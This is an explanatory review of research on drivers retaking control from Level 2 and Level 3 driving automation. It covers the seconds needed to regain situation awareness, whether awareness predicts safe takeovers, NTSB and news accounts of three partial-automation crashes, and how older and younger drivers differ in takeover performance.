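Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues tested anticipation of this kind in their 2016 simulator experiment, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*. In one condition, participants drove manually throughout. In the other four, the automation drove for more than a minute while they did a task inside the car and were told not to glance at the road ahead. They then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard, and eye tracking showed whether they looked towards it.

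Manual drivers detected nearly 40 percent more hazards than drivers who had only four seconds to regain awareness. Wright, Samuel and colleagues report in *Experienced drivers are quicker to achieve situation awareness than inexperienced drivers* that younger drivers busy with another task need at least eight seconds to become as aware as drivers who were always in control, although experienced drivers recover faster.

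The main strength of this experiment is its manual group, which gives a realistic standard for "full awareness", since nobody detects every hazard. Still, eight seconds is a rough figure. Samuel and colleagues tested only four intervals, so they could not have distinguished a true requirement of seven seconds from one of eight. They also used a single task and kept drivers' eyes off the road completely, whereas a real Level 3 driver might look up now and then. The eight seconds also end when the hazard may first appear, so the driver still needs time after that to respond.

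Lu and colleagues report that drivers in a Dutch experiment by Vlakveld and colleagues were more likely to detect hazards when they had six seconds than when they had four.

### Seven seconds to find the other cars

The other well-known figure comes from experiments at Delft University of Technology, in which people watched clips of motorway traffic and then rebuilt the scene on a map. In the first experiment, which used clips of 1 to 20 seconds, participants judged the number of cars more accurately as the clips got longer, until accuracy levelled off somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds (Lu, 2020, *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving*). Lu and colleagues later summarised the result as about seven seconds to know how many cars there are and where they are. Drivers needed up to 20 seconds to know the cars' relative speeds as well.

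So seven seconds is the lower end of a range, and in that time drivers learn only part of what they need to know. In Endsley's model, that part is mostly perception. Projection requires some idea of speed, which drivers took much longer to gain.

The method could make the estimate either too low or too high. Participants had no non-driving task to put down before a clip began, saw the road and mirrors on one monitor, and did not have to steer, each of which could make them faster than drivers in a car. But they were also trying to memorise every car, including harmless ones, and a driver who only has to avoid a collision can ignore some of them.

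The clips in the first experiment also contained no hazards, so participants had no particular reason to care about what they saw. A hazard might help drivers remember a scene by giving it meaning, much as expert chess players remember positions from real games better than random ones. It might also make them remember less by holding their gaze on one spot. In their 2020 study, Lu and colleagues tested this with students aged 22 to 29, comparing clips in which the car ahead braked to a standstill with clips that had no hazard. The hazard made little difference to how well participants rebuilt the scene, except in the one-second clips, where they did worse with a hazard, presumably because the stopped car kept their eyes off the rear-view mirror.

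Participants also had to choose whether to brake, steer left, steer right or do nothing. Lu reports that even after watching for nine seconds, they chose correctly in only 75 percent of the hazard scenes. These clips ended with the stopped car about 20 metres ahead, less than a second away at their speed of 100 km/h, so braking alone could no longer prevent a collision.

The similar results from Delft and from Samuel's team only partly support each other, because the Delft experiments tested memory for surrounding cars and Samuel's team tested whether drivers looked for hidden hazards. The Delft experiments also had no manual drivers for comparison, and nobody knows whether a person who has been driving for ten minutes could place every car on the map either.

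### Why hands return before understanding

Drivers can have their hands back on the wheel within about a second and a half of a takeover request. Lu and colleagues note that simulator studies have found average takeover times as short as about one second in urgent situations. For several seconds after taking over, the driver controls the car with only a partial idea of what is around it.

Drivers can grip the wheel without knowing anything about the traffic, because the wheel is always in the same place and the alert is enough to start the movement. They need several separate glances to understand the traffic.

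Drivers take especially long to judge the speed of other cars because they cannot do it from a single brief look. Suppose a car is 60 metres behind and gaining at 20 km/h, the usual speed difference in the 2020 Delft clips. In one second it comes 5.6 metres closer, and its image in the mirror grows by only about a tenth. The driver has to keep watching, or look again later and compare, before the speed difference becomes obvious.

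Pampel, Large and colleagues, in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, explain the gap by dividing driving into levels. Holding a lane and a steady speed is so well practised that it needs little conscious thought. Deciding whether to change lanes is tactical, and the driver must scan the road and judge what others are doing. Pampel and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Damböck and colleagues in which drivers controlled the car well enough with four seconds' notice but made more timely lane changes with eight.

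In a simulator experiment, Pampel and colleagues gave 16 drivers either 5 or 50 seconds' notice of a non-emergency takeover, after they had either played a tablet game or monitored the system. Over the first minute of manual driving, drivers controlled their speed better and showed more appropriate awareness after the longer notice, and also when they had monitored the system. Surprisingly, drivers who had monitored the system kept their lane less well for the first ten seconds, so attention to the road beforehand evidently does not guarantee good steering immediately after a takeover. Fifty seconds' notice is realistic only when the takeover is predictable, as when the car approaches a known motorway exit.

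### How far the car travels in the meantime

At 110 km/h, a car travels about 30.6 metres every second, which is about 214 metres in seven seconds and 244 metres in eight. The table lists the recovery times and the distances travelled, with 60 km/h included for comparison because BMW's Level 3 system worked only up to that speed.

| Time | What drivers have typically regained | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 110 km/h |
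|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s | Hands on the wheel | 25 m | 46 m |
| 4 s | Some hazard detection, but well below manual driving | 67 m | 122 m |
| 7 s | Number and position of nearby cars | 117 m | 214 m |
| 8 s | Hazard detection close to manual driving | 133 m | 244 m |
| 20 s | Relative speeds of nearby cars as well | 333 m | 611 m |

These distances do not include braking distance. A driver who waited eight seconds at 110 km/h and then braked firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, would travel another 67 metres before stopping, for a total of 311 metres.

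Drivers can act sooner than that. Someone who sees a stopped car ahead can start braking before knowing what is in the next lane, although a car close behind makes that riskier. The car can also help by slowing down. If it brakes at a gentle 2 metres per second squared from the moment of the request, it covers 180 metres in eight seconds instead of 244, and its speed drops to about 52 km/h. The same legal time budget can therefore leave the driver at quite different speeds and distances from a hazard, depending on what the car does while the driver regains awareness.

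## Does better awareness make takeovers safer?

Drivers who are more aware of the road tend to respond to a takeover request sooner, but it is much less certain that they then handle the car more safely. Some experiments have found safer takeovers among more aware drivers and others have not, perhaps because many takeovers require little knowledge of the surrounding traffic. Crashes on real roads show what can happen when a driver has almost no awareness, but they provide little evidence about whether a driver who is awake and partly aware would be safer with more awareness.

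### An experiment with ten outcomes

Kexin Liang and colleagues tested the link between awareness and takeover safety in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Their 57 drivers, aged 18 to 72, each made nine takeovers in a simulator, one for every combination of three traffic densities and three versions of a memory task. The task was to watch a blue box change position and press a button when it matched a remembered position. After 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving on a motorway, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would hit a crash scene. Drivers had to take over at once, change lanes and then hand control back. The analysis covers 466 takeovers.

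Liang and colleagues measured situation awareness by combining drivers' ratings with their eye movements in the 30 seconds before the takeover request. After each takeover, drivers rated how well they had understood the situation, how much attention they had to spare, how alert they had been before the request and how well they had anticipated what to do.

They also measured spare capacity, which is how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the takeover. This is not the same as working memory capacity. The measure also included eye movements, this time recorded during the takeover.

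The researchers then trained XGBoost models to predict ten outcomes. The simplest models used only driver characteristics, such as age, driving experience, trust in the automation and driving style. The table shows how much the typical prediction error fell when the researchers added awareness or spare capacity to these models; "n.s." means the change was not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Awareness added | Spare capacity added |
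|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | 9.2% | 2.8% (n.s.) |
| Time to look at the road | 9.7% | 1.2% (n.s.) |
| Takeover time | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Feeling of having enough time | 0.3% (n.s.) | 3.9% (n.s.) |
| Perceived risk of a crash | 13.0% | 25.9% |
| Satisfaction with own performance | 16.3% | 37.1% |
| Minimum time-to-collision | −0.8% (n.s.) | 3.0% (n.s.) |
| Maximum steering angle | 3.4% (n.s.) | 10.0% |
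| Maximum acceleration | 0.7% (n.s.) | 13.9% |
| Maximum deceleration | 2.6% (n.s.) | 13.1% |

More aware drivers looked up and pressed the button sooner, but awareness did not significantly improve the prediction of any of the four driving measures. Spare capacity improved the prediction of three, and drivers with less of it steered, accelerated and braked more sharply. Neither awareness nor spare capacity helped predict minimum time-to-collision, the closest of the ten outcomes to a measure of danger. Its best predictors were distance driven in the past year and age, and older drivers tended to keep a longer time-to-collision.

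These percentages measure how much prediction improved, not how much faster an aware driver is. They can also make small improvements look large. For the button press, adding awareness cut the typical prediction error from 0.68 to 0.62 seconds.

Some of the results partly follow from how the researchers measured things. The best predictor of how soon drivers looked at the road was how often they had looked at it in the previous 30 seconds, and people who look up often are more likely to be looking up when the request comes. Spare capacity had an advantage as a predictor because some of its measures came from the takeover being predicted. For example, a driver who struggles to find a gap will probably spend longer looking at the mirrors. Awareness and spare capacity also overlap, since "spare attention" in the awareness score and "spare capacity" are both what the driver has available minus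 demand. Liang and colleagues did not examine how closely the two were correlated.

The experiment may also have missed the main benefit of awareness, because none of its ten outcomes measured how close drivers came to cars in the next lane. If time-to-collision refers to the crash ahead, as its definition suggests, a driver who waits for a safe gap without braking scores worse than one who pulls out at once in front of another car.

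### A weak link on average

Earlier experiments have had mixed results on whether awareness makes takeovers safer. Liang and colleagues cite a 2013 study by van den Beukel and van der Voort and a 2022 study by Tan and Zhang in which more aware drivers completed more takeovers safely. Schnebelen and colleagues also found higher awareness scores among drivers who avoided a collision. But Agrawal and Peeta (2021) found that awareness before the takeover had no significant effect on collision risk, the intensity of the driver's response or the car's path. Mental stress made these outcomes worse.

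Reviews covering a wider range of tasks find a positive but limited relationship between awareness and performance. A team led by Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26, so awareness accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. If both are normally distributed, someone in the top half for awareness has about a 58 percent chance of being in the top half for performance. Individual results could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. A more recent review of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association as moderate.

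Reviewers can overstate the link by favouring statistically significant results. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticises a 2019 review by Endsley on these grounds. In a study with 20 participants, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be significant at the 5 percent level. If the true correlation is 0.26, any significant positive result from a study of that size will therefore overestimate it.

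Poor measurement has the opposite effect, making a correlation look weaker than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not random error. If the awareness and performance scores each had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as only 0.26. Better tests might therefore reveal a stronger link.

### How much depends on the hazard

What is on the road can also affect how well a takeover goes. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared two hazards in a simulator with 38 drivers, whose average age was 28. One hazard was a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped, and the other was a stopped or crashed car blocking the left lane. Before each takeover request, drivers held a conversation, did a memory task or had no extra task.

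Without an extra task, drivers took about 15 seconds from their first input to clear the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to clear the car. They also braked harder for the pedestrian. The conversation and the memory task did not significantly change these times.

The hazard mattered more than what drivers had been doing beforehand. Azimi and colleagues did not measure awareness, so their study cannot show whether the hazard also mattered more than awareness. They recorded heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity, but did not test whether these signals predict how a takeover will go.

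The longer time for the pedestrian does not necessarily mean worse driving either, because a person standing in the road may force the driver to stop, whereas the driver can pass a car that blocks one lane. The experiment was also too small to rule out a meaningful effect of the extra tasks. With the pedestrian, the memory task could have shortened the manoeuvre by as much as 2.4 seconds or lengthened it by as much as 2.5. Drivers rated the memory task as less mentally demanding than having no task, so it may not have burdened them much.

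### What else could explain the link?

Drivers who rate their awareness after a takeover already know how it went, and this may affect their ratings. Someone who nearly crashed, for example, may conclude that they didn't understand the traffic. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, awareness improved predictions of satisfaction the most, and drivers rated both in the same questionnaire. *Retrieving vehicle control after automation*, a University of Twente thesis, also fits this explanation. Self-ratings on SART correlated with the number of successful takeovers, but scores on SAGAT, which tests what drivers know, did not.

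Eye movements that Liang and colleagues recorded before the takeover request also helped predict how soon drivers responded, so hindsight cannot explain everything. SAGAT may also have failed to predict success because its questions covered things that drivers did not need to know or had already forgotten.

The time budget is another possible explanation. Lu and colleagues report that drivers in the experiment by van den Beukel and van der Voort had fewer accidents and rated their awareness higher when they had more time. In a 2015 experiment by Mok and colleagues, few drivers handled a hazard safely with two seconds' notice, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better.

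More time can prevent a crash even if it doesn't improve the driver's awareness. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and its driver starts braking 1.5 seconds after the takeover request, at 7 metres per second squared. The car needs 109 metres to stop. With a two-second time budget, the hazard is 60 metres away at the request, and the car will hit it however well the driver understands the scene. With eight seconds, the hazard is 240 metres away and the car stops with 131 metres to spare, even if the driver only braked because of the alarm. If drivers with more time were also more aware, a researcher who pooled the two groups would find that more aware drivers crashed less, although awareness had made no difference.

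Driving ability is harder to rule out as an explanation, because people who are quick at finding hazards may also be good at steering, and both skills may come from the same practice. Liang and colleagues partly allowed for this by starting with driver characteristics, but a questionnaire about experience and style cannot fully measure a driver's ability.

A stronger test would change what drivers know while keeping the time budget, the hazard and the preceding task the same. For example, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of the drivers a display showing where the nearby cars are. Even then, the display might work by suggesting a manoeuvre rather than by improving understanding. Bakdash and co-authors warn that measures which improve awareness may not meaningfully improve performance.

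### When drivers need to know about other traffic

Many simulated takeovers require only braking. In these, a driver who brakes at the alarm without noticing anything else may do as well as one who knows the position of every car. Such cases weaken the average correlation between awareness and takeover performance, even if awareness is vital in other situations. If the correlation were 0.6 in a quarter of situations and zero in the rest, the average would be 0.15.

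Knowledge of other traffic plausibly matters more when the driver has to change lanes or when another car is close behind, but there is little evidence for this. Liang and colleagues varied the traffic, but their main results pool all nine scenarios. They also cite a 2024 study by Jia, Huang and Du, in which greater awareness of surrounding vehicles did not always go with a shorter takeover time, especially in complex situations, and did not necessarily improve acceleration, minimum time-to-collision or deviation from the road. A longer takeover time is not always a fault, since a driver who has seen a car alongside may have good reason to wait, but the lack of improvement in the other measures is harder to explain.

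Lacuna Agency's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge*, a simulator project published by the British government, aimed to determine how much awareness drivers need to take over safely. A single threshold would be hard to justify if stopping behind a queue requires much less awareness than moving into a busy lane.

### Three Level 2 crashes

Investigators can sometimes reconstruct where a driver was looking before a crash. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two such cases from 2024. Both crashes happened at night and involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E with the hands-free Level 2 system BlueCruise switched on. In both cases, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the collision.

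In San Antonio, a 44-year-old man travelling at about 120 km/h hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing its driver. He had a clear view for about 12 seconds but told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." During the last five seconds he looked mostly at the central screen, which would have been showing directions to a charging station. The NTSB gives his total time looking ahead as at most 0.4 seconds in one passage and about one second in another. His final glance at the road lasted 0.2 seconds.

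That glance was probably too short for him to recognise a stopped car he did not expect. The NTSB cites laboratory research in which younger participants needed about a quarter of a second, and older ones nearly half a second, to detect sudden hazards with 80 percent accuracy. Half the scenes in that experiment contained a hazard. In another experiment, where only 1 percent of scenes did, people missed 57 percent of the hazards. The driver's earlier glances were also too brief to compensate for the short final one, but each reset the timer of Ford's distraction alert. The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout the last five seconds.

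An alert to look at the road had sounded eight seconds before the impact, when the Honda was about 267 metres away. In the simulator experiment by Samuel and colleagues, eight seconds was enough for drivers to detect hazards about as well as manual drivers. This driver had the same amount of time but did not spend it watching the road. According to the NTSB, he failed to respond because he was distracted and relied too much on the automation.

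The eye data from the second crash, in Philadelphia, were quite different. The monitoring system recorded the 23-year-old driver looking ahead for the full five seconds before she hit a stationary car and pushed it into another. Two men died. However, a picture from two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone in front of her. The NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the state's legal standard and found that she was driving about 27 mph over the limit. In its summary, the NTSB says cannabis may have worsened the effects of alcohol.

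Her speed alone greatly reduced the time she had to respond. The road allowed a clear view of about 160 metres, though a car ahead may have blocked part of it. At 72 mph, a driver braking at 7 metres per second squared would have had about 2.6 seconds to notice the stopped car and start braking. At the 45 mph limit, the driver would have had about 6.5 seconds. We therefore cannot say how much of the outcome was due to lost awareness.

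The third crash happened near Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026. According to KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates*, a Tesla sped past flares and cones into a closed section of motorway and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told police he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 feature, switched on. Police said he was not drunk. EconoTimes' *Tesla Driver Said He Was Asleep Before I-80 Crash Injured Two Officers* notes that reports differ on whether the feature was active. If the driver's account is right, he had no awareness of the road.

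### What crash reports leave out

No one tested these drivers' awareness, so investigators had to infer it from eye movements, statements and the absence of braking. This can again lead to circular reasoning, with a bad response as the main evidence for lost awareness. The San Antonio case provides stronger evidence than most because the car recorded the driver's glances independently of the outcome.

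Crash investigators also see only the lapses that end in a crash. Many other drivers may have looked at a screen for just as long without crashing, and unless researchers know how many, they cannot calculate how much a given lapse raises the risk.

Official crash counts do not show how often takeovers fail. In the United States, manufacturers must report a crash to the federal road safety agency if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets at least one of five conditions, such as a death or an airbag deployment. Ford submitted 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. The NTSB concludes that the federal data are probably incomplete. Level 3 crashes are reported under a separate requirement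 that also covers Levels 4 and 5, so those counts can include crashes in which there was no driver to take over.

Two of the three drivers were under 25, but three crashes chosen for their severity cannot show that young drivers are at greater risk. Even with a complete count of crashes, we would need to know how far each age group drives with the automation on. If drivers under 25 had 20 percent of the crashes and drove 10 percent of the distance, their crash rate per mile would be twice the average for all drivers. If they had the same share of crashes but drove 30 percent of the distance, their rate would be two-thirds of the average. The same limits apply to comparisons by driving experience.

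Naturalistic studies, which record people driving their own cars for weeks or months, can supply this information if researchers report how far drivers of each age and experience level drove with the automation on. They also capture lapses that end harmlessly. But crashes are rare, so researchers usually compare glances, hard braking or near misses instead. Hard braking can be ambiguous, because the driver may have been slow to notice a hazard or may have responded correctly to one that appeared without warning.

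## How do awareness and takeover differ with age?

Drivers over 60 seem to know about as much about the traffic as younger drivers when they take over, although few experiments have tested this. They often respond more slowly, mainly when another task has absorbed them, and many then brake more and leave more room. Researchers disagree about whether this caution makes up for the slower response or shows that the driver is struggling. Drivers aged around 20 spend more of an automated journey on other activities, especially their phones, and drive faster once they have control.

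### Awareness at the moment of takeover

Murzello's (2022) thesis, *Age Differences in the Situation Awareness and Takeover Performance*, compares 24 young and 24 middle-aged drivers in a simulated Level 3 car at the University of Waterloo in Canada. It was also meant to include older drivers, but COVID-19 prevented this. Participants drove on straight and curved stretches of motorway and city road, manually or with the automation on, and with or without a distracting task.

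The young drivers scored significantly higher than the middle-aged drivers on SAGAT, a test in which the experimenter freezes the scene and asks the driver about it. SAGAT relies on memory, so the middle-aged drivers may have seen just as much and forgotten more of it. Age had no significant effect on how quickly drivers perceived a hazard, how quickly they took over or how smoothly they then drove. But with only 24 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect on takeover.

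The same laboratory returned to the subject in *Examining Driver Situation Awareness in the Takeover Process of Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ding, Murzello and colleagues, 2024). Murzello and both thesis supervisors co-wrote it, so we should not count it as separate evidence on age unless it used different drivers.

Martinez and Huang (2024), in *From young to old*, tested ten drivers aged 65 to 76 and eleven aged 18 to 29 in a simulated Level 3 car. The car travelled at 65 mph (105 km/h) in the middle lane while the drivers watched a TED talk. About every two minutes, roadworks blocked the lane and the car issued a takeover request, giving drivers seven seconds to respond. At the same time, cars behind in one of the outer lanes closed to about 12 metres, so only the other outer lane was safe. Drivers tapped the brake when they had taken in the situation. The screen then went dark and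 they answered three questions, one each on perception, comprehension and projection.

The older drivers averaged 2.11 out of 3 and the younger drivers 1.95, but the difference was not significant. However, the older drivers took 4.67 seconds to tap the brake and the younger ones 3.85. At 65 mph, a car covers 24 metres in that extra 0.8 seconds.

Each driver ended the scene by tapping the brake, so the older group, which was slower, had 0.8 seconds longer to look around. Older drivers evidently knew as much as younger ones by the time they felt ready to act, but they might have known less if everyone had seen the scene for the same length of time. The groups were also small. Judging by the standard errors, the older group's true average awareness score could be anywhere from 0.2 points below the younger group's to 0.5 points above it.

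Martinez and Huang call the time before the tap "information processing time", but it includes the time taken to move a foot to the pedal, so some of the 0.8 seconds may be due to slower movement.

### Displays that show where the other cars are

Martinez and Huang also varied the form of the takeover request. The driver's seat vibrated, either alone or with a picture on the screen. Some signals showed where other vehicles were, some indicated which lane to move into, and a plain signal indicated only that it was time to take over.

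Drivers in both age groups had the highest awareness scores when the signals showed where the vehicles were, averaging 2.22, compared with 2.00 for instructions and 1.87 for plain signals. Drivers also responded faster when a picture accompanied the vibration about other vehicles, taking 3.84 seconds instead of 4.48. More than half of the 21 participants preferred warnings about the location of other vehicles or obstacles, and only two preferred instructions.

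The improvement in awareness may be partly an effect of the test. For one question, drivers had to say from which side the closest car behind was approaching. The seat had just vibrated on that side, so they could answer correctly without having looked in a mirror. Adding a plain red circle to the plain vibration cut the average score from 2.34 to 1.40, which is difficult to explain. Each driver had only two takeovers with the plain signals, so chance may have played a large part.

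Nothing in the experiment suggests that older drivers need a different kind of display from younger ones. But a display that helps everyone could help older drivers more if it removes the need for a search that takes them longer.

### Where older drivers look

Older drivers may maintain their awareness by watching the road more during automation. Huang and Pitts, cited by Martinez and Huang, used eye tracking and found that older adults checked the driving environment more often than younger adults while watching a video. In an earlier study by the same pair, older adults said they prioritized watching the road even though the experimenters had told them to watch the video. If so, the two age groups in these experiments were not really doing the same task, and older drivers had an advantage when the takeover request came.

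Other gaze findings are less favorable to older drivers. *Age-related differences in takeover performance* (Pan et al., 2024) compared 42 drivers with an average age of 65.5 and 40 with an average age of 37.2 in a simulated Level 2 car. The older drivers looked at each spot for longer and made smaller eye movements, which Pan and colleagues regard as poorer visual exploration.

Ding (2025), in *Using eye tracking to study the takeover process in conditionally automated driving*, found almost the opposite in a Level 3 simulator at Waterloo, where older drivers scanned the scene more widely during a takeover than younger ones. Ding takes this as a sign that the older drivers had difficulty deciding what mattered most under time pressure. If Ding used recordings from Murzello's experiment, which included nobody beyond middle age, these "older" drivers would be younger than those in most other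 studies.

Researchers have interpreted both narrow and wide scanning as signs of difficulty in older drivers. Both interpretations could be right, because the best way to scan depends on the situation. A driver supervising a Level 2 car on a quiet road has time to look widely and probably should. A driver with a few seconds to avoid a stopped car needs to find that car and check one mirror, and every other glance uses up time. But a gaze pattern is weak evidence of difficulty unless it accompanies worse awareness or a worse takeover. In Ding's thesis, drivers with better awareness and better takeovers had no consistent pattern of eye movements between the takeover request and perceiving the hazard.

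The smaller eye movements that Pan and colleagues recorded in older drivers could mean that these drivers checked their mirrors less, because looking at a door mirror takes a large eye movement and usually a turn of the head. They could also mean that older drivers checked their mirrors just as often but made many more small eye movements while watching the road. To find out which, researchers would have to count glances at each mirror, separately before the takeover request and in the seconds after it.

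### Takeover times that match, until the driver is reading aloud

Several simulator experiments have found older drivers as quick to take over as younger ones. Körber and colleagues (2016) had drivers answer questions over a hands-free phone, then take over in no, medium or heavy traffic. *Investigating the effects of age and disengagement in driving* (Li, Blythe and colleagues, 2019) reports that age had no significant effect on these drivers' takeover time. Miller and colleagues (2016) also found no significant effect of age, whether drivers had been watching a film, reading a story on a tablet or monitoring the car. Molnar (2017) found that drivers aged 65 to 75 behaved much like those aged 25 to 45, but gave drivers no other task and let them choose when to switch the automation on.

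Clark and Feng also found no overall age difference in response time. *Limited Self-Driving Vehicle Automation* (Clark, 2016) describes their experiment in detail. 17 younger people (aged 18 to 35) and 18 older people (aged 62 to 81) each drove a simulator along a rural highway and took over 12 times before roadworks. Two beeps gave either 4.5 or 7.5 seconds' notice, and the car kept control until that time was up. During the automated stretches, participants could do whatever they liked.

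Younger drivers took an average of 2.18 seconds to return a hand to the wheel or a foot to a pedal, and older drivers took 1.80 seconds. The difference is not significant, and the older average excludes two people who were always in position before the alert or kept their hands and feet there throughout. Including them would presumably have lowered the older average further. Returning a hand to the wheel only prepares a driver to take over, and the car would not have let them steer any earlier.

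Older drivers took 1.50 seconds to respond when given 7.5 seconds' notice and 2.09 seconds when given 4.5. Clark concludes that they benefited more than younger drivers from a longer warning. This may be a chance result, because the difference came mostly from the nine older drivers who had been busiest with other activities. The beeps were also the same in both cases, so it is hard to see how anyone could have known within two seconds how much notice they had been given.

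Li and colleagues tested more people and controlled what they did before the takeover. They compared 39 drivers aged 60 to 81 with 37 aged 20 to 35. After a minute of automated driving, a stationary car blocked the road, and the simulator issued a takeover request 20 seconds before the driver's car would reach it. Each person took over once after monitoring the automation and once after reading aloud from a tablet placed well to the left of the steering wheel. The table shows the averages.

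| | Younger, monitoring | Younger, reading aloud | Older, monitoring | Older, reading aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes, hands and feet in position | 1.30 s | 2.12 s | 1.37 s | 2.92 s |
| Takeover time | 2.60 s | 3.10 s | 2.35 s | 4.47 s |
| Indicator on for lane change | 6.58 s | 7.41 s | 6.56 s | 10.09 s |
| Time-to-collision when clear of the lane | 10.53 s | 10.14 s | 11.96 s | 8.68 s |

Averaged over both conditions, monitoring the automation and reading aloud, older drivers took 3.38 seconds to take over and younger drivers took 2.84, a significant difference. Older drivers were slightly faster than younger ones after monitoring, so the delay came entirely from takeovers after reading aloud. Reading aloud added about half a second to younger drivers' takeover time and more than two seconds to older drivers'.

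After reading aloud, older drivers fell further behind younger drivers at each step of the takeover. They were 0.8 seconds later getting into position, 1.4 seconds later making their first input and 2.7 seconds later switching on the indicator. Slower movement can explain some of the early delay, but with their hands already on the wheel, they did not need another 1.3 seconds to push the indicator stalk. They probably also took longer to decide what to do, or chose not to rush because they had so much time left.

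Pan and colleagues found that older drivers took longer to take over at Level 2. The hazard appeared either about seven and a half minutes or more than 38 minutes into the drive. Older drivers were less likely to become drowsy, which should have helped them late in a long drive, but they still took over less well than younger ones. They also used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the car ahead, for less of the drive. They must therefore have spent more time controlling their own speed, which should have kept them more engaged in driving.

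### How older drivers handle the car

Körber and colleagues found that older drivers braked more often and kept a longer time-to-collision with other road users. This suggests that their takeovers were safer, or at least more careful.

Clark found that older drivers were more cautious than younger drivers after a takeover, but rougher with the pedals. In the 122 metres between the takeover and the roadworks, older drivers averaged 51 km/h and younger drivers 65 km/h, down from 72 km/h under automation. Older drivers strayed slightly less from their line. But their average brake input was nearly four times as strong (3.89 metres per second squared, against 1.01), and they pressed the accelerator harder. Steering did not differ significantly between the groups.

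The steadier lane keeping may be partly due to the lower speed. A slower driver has more time to correct an error before the car has travelled far, so measured lane keeping could be better without any difference in skill.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, age had no overall effect on time-to-collision, but older drivers turned the wheel more sharply. The standard deviation of their steering angle was 8.5 degrees, compared with 5.2 degrees for younger drivers. Their resulting acceleration, which combines peak forward or backward acceleration with peak sideways acceleration, was 2.95 m/s², compared with 2.26 m/s² for younger drivers.

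Reading aloud did not significantly change either of these differences, although it had greatly increased the difference in takeover time. If older drivers had steered sharply because they took over late, they should have steered more smoothly after monitoring the road, when they were no later than other drivers. Their sharper steering may therefore have more to do with how they change lanes, or with the feel of the simulator, than with lost awareness.

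Nobody in that experiment crashed. The one near miss involved an older driver who had been reading on the city road and cleared the stationary car's lane with 1.38 seconds to spare. Group averages of eight seconds or more can therefore include a dangerous takeover.

Pan and colleagues found a clearer disadvantage for older drivers at Level 2. Older drivers had a higher maximum resulting acceleration and weaved more in their lane. Among drivers overall, doing a non-driving task raised the collision rate. Older drivers spent less time looking at such tasks.

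### Why the results conflict

Experiments mostly suggest that older drivers are slower to take over on average, but the results conflict on how well these drivers handle the car afterwards. Differences in study design account for much of this conflict. Pooled analyses suggest that age explains only a small share of the variation between drivers.

| Study | Ages compared | Before the takeover | Older drivers' response | Older drivers' handling |
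|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 18–35 and 62–81 | Whatever they chose | No clear difference | Slower, harder braking, slightly steadier line |
| Li and colleagues | 20–35 and 60–81 | Monitoring or reading aloud | Slower after reading aloud | Sharper steering, similar time-to-collision |
| Pan and colleagues | Averages of 37.2 and 65.5 | Monitoring or tasks of their choice, at Level 2 | Slower | Higher acceleration, more weaving |
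| Martinez and Huang | 18–29 and 65–76 | Watching a talk | 0.8 s slower | Not tested |

One difference between the experiments is how freely drivers could look up from their tasks. Drivers who can look up from a conversation or a film may keep some track of the road, and older people seem particularly inclined to do so. Li and colleagues made this difficult by having drivers read aloud with their heads turned away from the road, and they note that earlier studies had let participants interrupt their tasks. Their experiment shows what happens when an older driver is fully absorbed in a task. Experiments that allow interruptions are closer to what older drivers would choose to do, at least while self-driving cars are still a novelty.

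Response times also depend on the time budget. Li and colleagues cite the 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, in which drivers braked after 2.06 seconds with a five-second budget and after 3.10 seconds with a seven-second budget. Older drivers took 4.47 seconds with a 20-second budget, but they would probably have acted sooner with only seven seconds, so we cannot subtract 4.47 from seven to estimate how much time they would have had left. They may not have acted as well under that pressure, however. Li and colleagues chose 20 seconds partly because stress can impair older people's decisions, and a long budget may hide problems that a short one would reveal.

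A group of older drivers aged 60 to 81 includes people still in work and people two decades older, so its average may not represent either. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the standard deviation of takeover time was 1.71 seconds for older drivers and 0.86 for younger ones. Part of that spread comes from combining the two tasks, but after allowing for this, the standard deviations were still about 1.3 and 0.8 seconds. Some older drivers must have been as fast as the younger group. Differences in ability, such as working memory capacity, could explain some of this spread. Yan, Wang and He (2026), in *The Impact of Working Memory Capacity on Takeover Performance Among Older Drivers*, studied 24 people because it was unclear whether a decline in working memory capacity affects takeovers at Level 2.

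The choice of younger drivers also affects the comparison. In Clark's experiment they were psychology students with an average age of 19.9, many of whom can have driven for only a few years. People of 70 may have half a century more experience, which could offset any effects of ageing. The younger drivers in the study by Pan and colleagues averaged 37, an age at which most people have plenty of experience and little decline, which may help explain why the older group compared badly with them.

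Older volunteers also tend to be unusually healthy. Clark notes that they generally have more education, more money and better cognitive functioning than older people as a whole. Screening can widen the gap. Martinez and Huang excluded people with cognitive or neurological impairments, and both they and Clark avoided people prone to motion sickness. All the studies that describe their recruitment required active drivers, so they missed people who had given up driving because they found it too hard. But Clark says healthy, well-off older people are also the most likely to buy an expensive automated car first, so the results may be a fair guide to the first owners, though a poor one to later owners.

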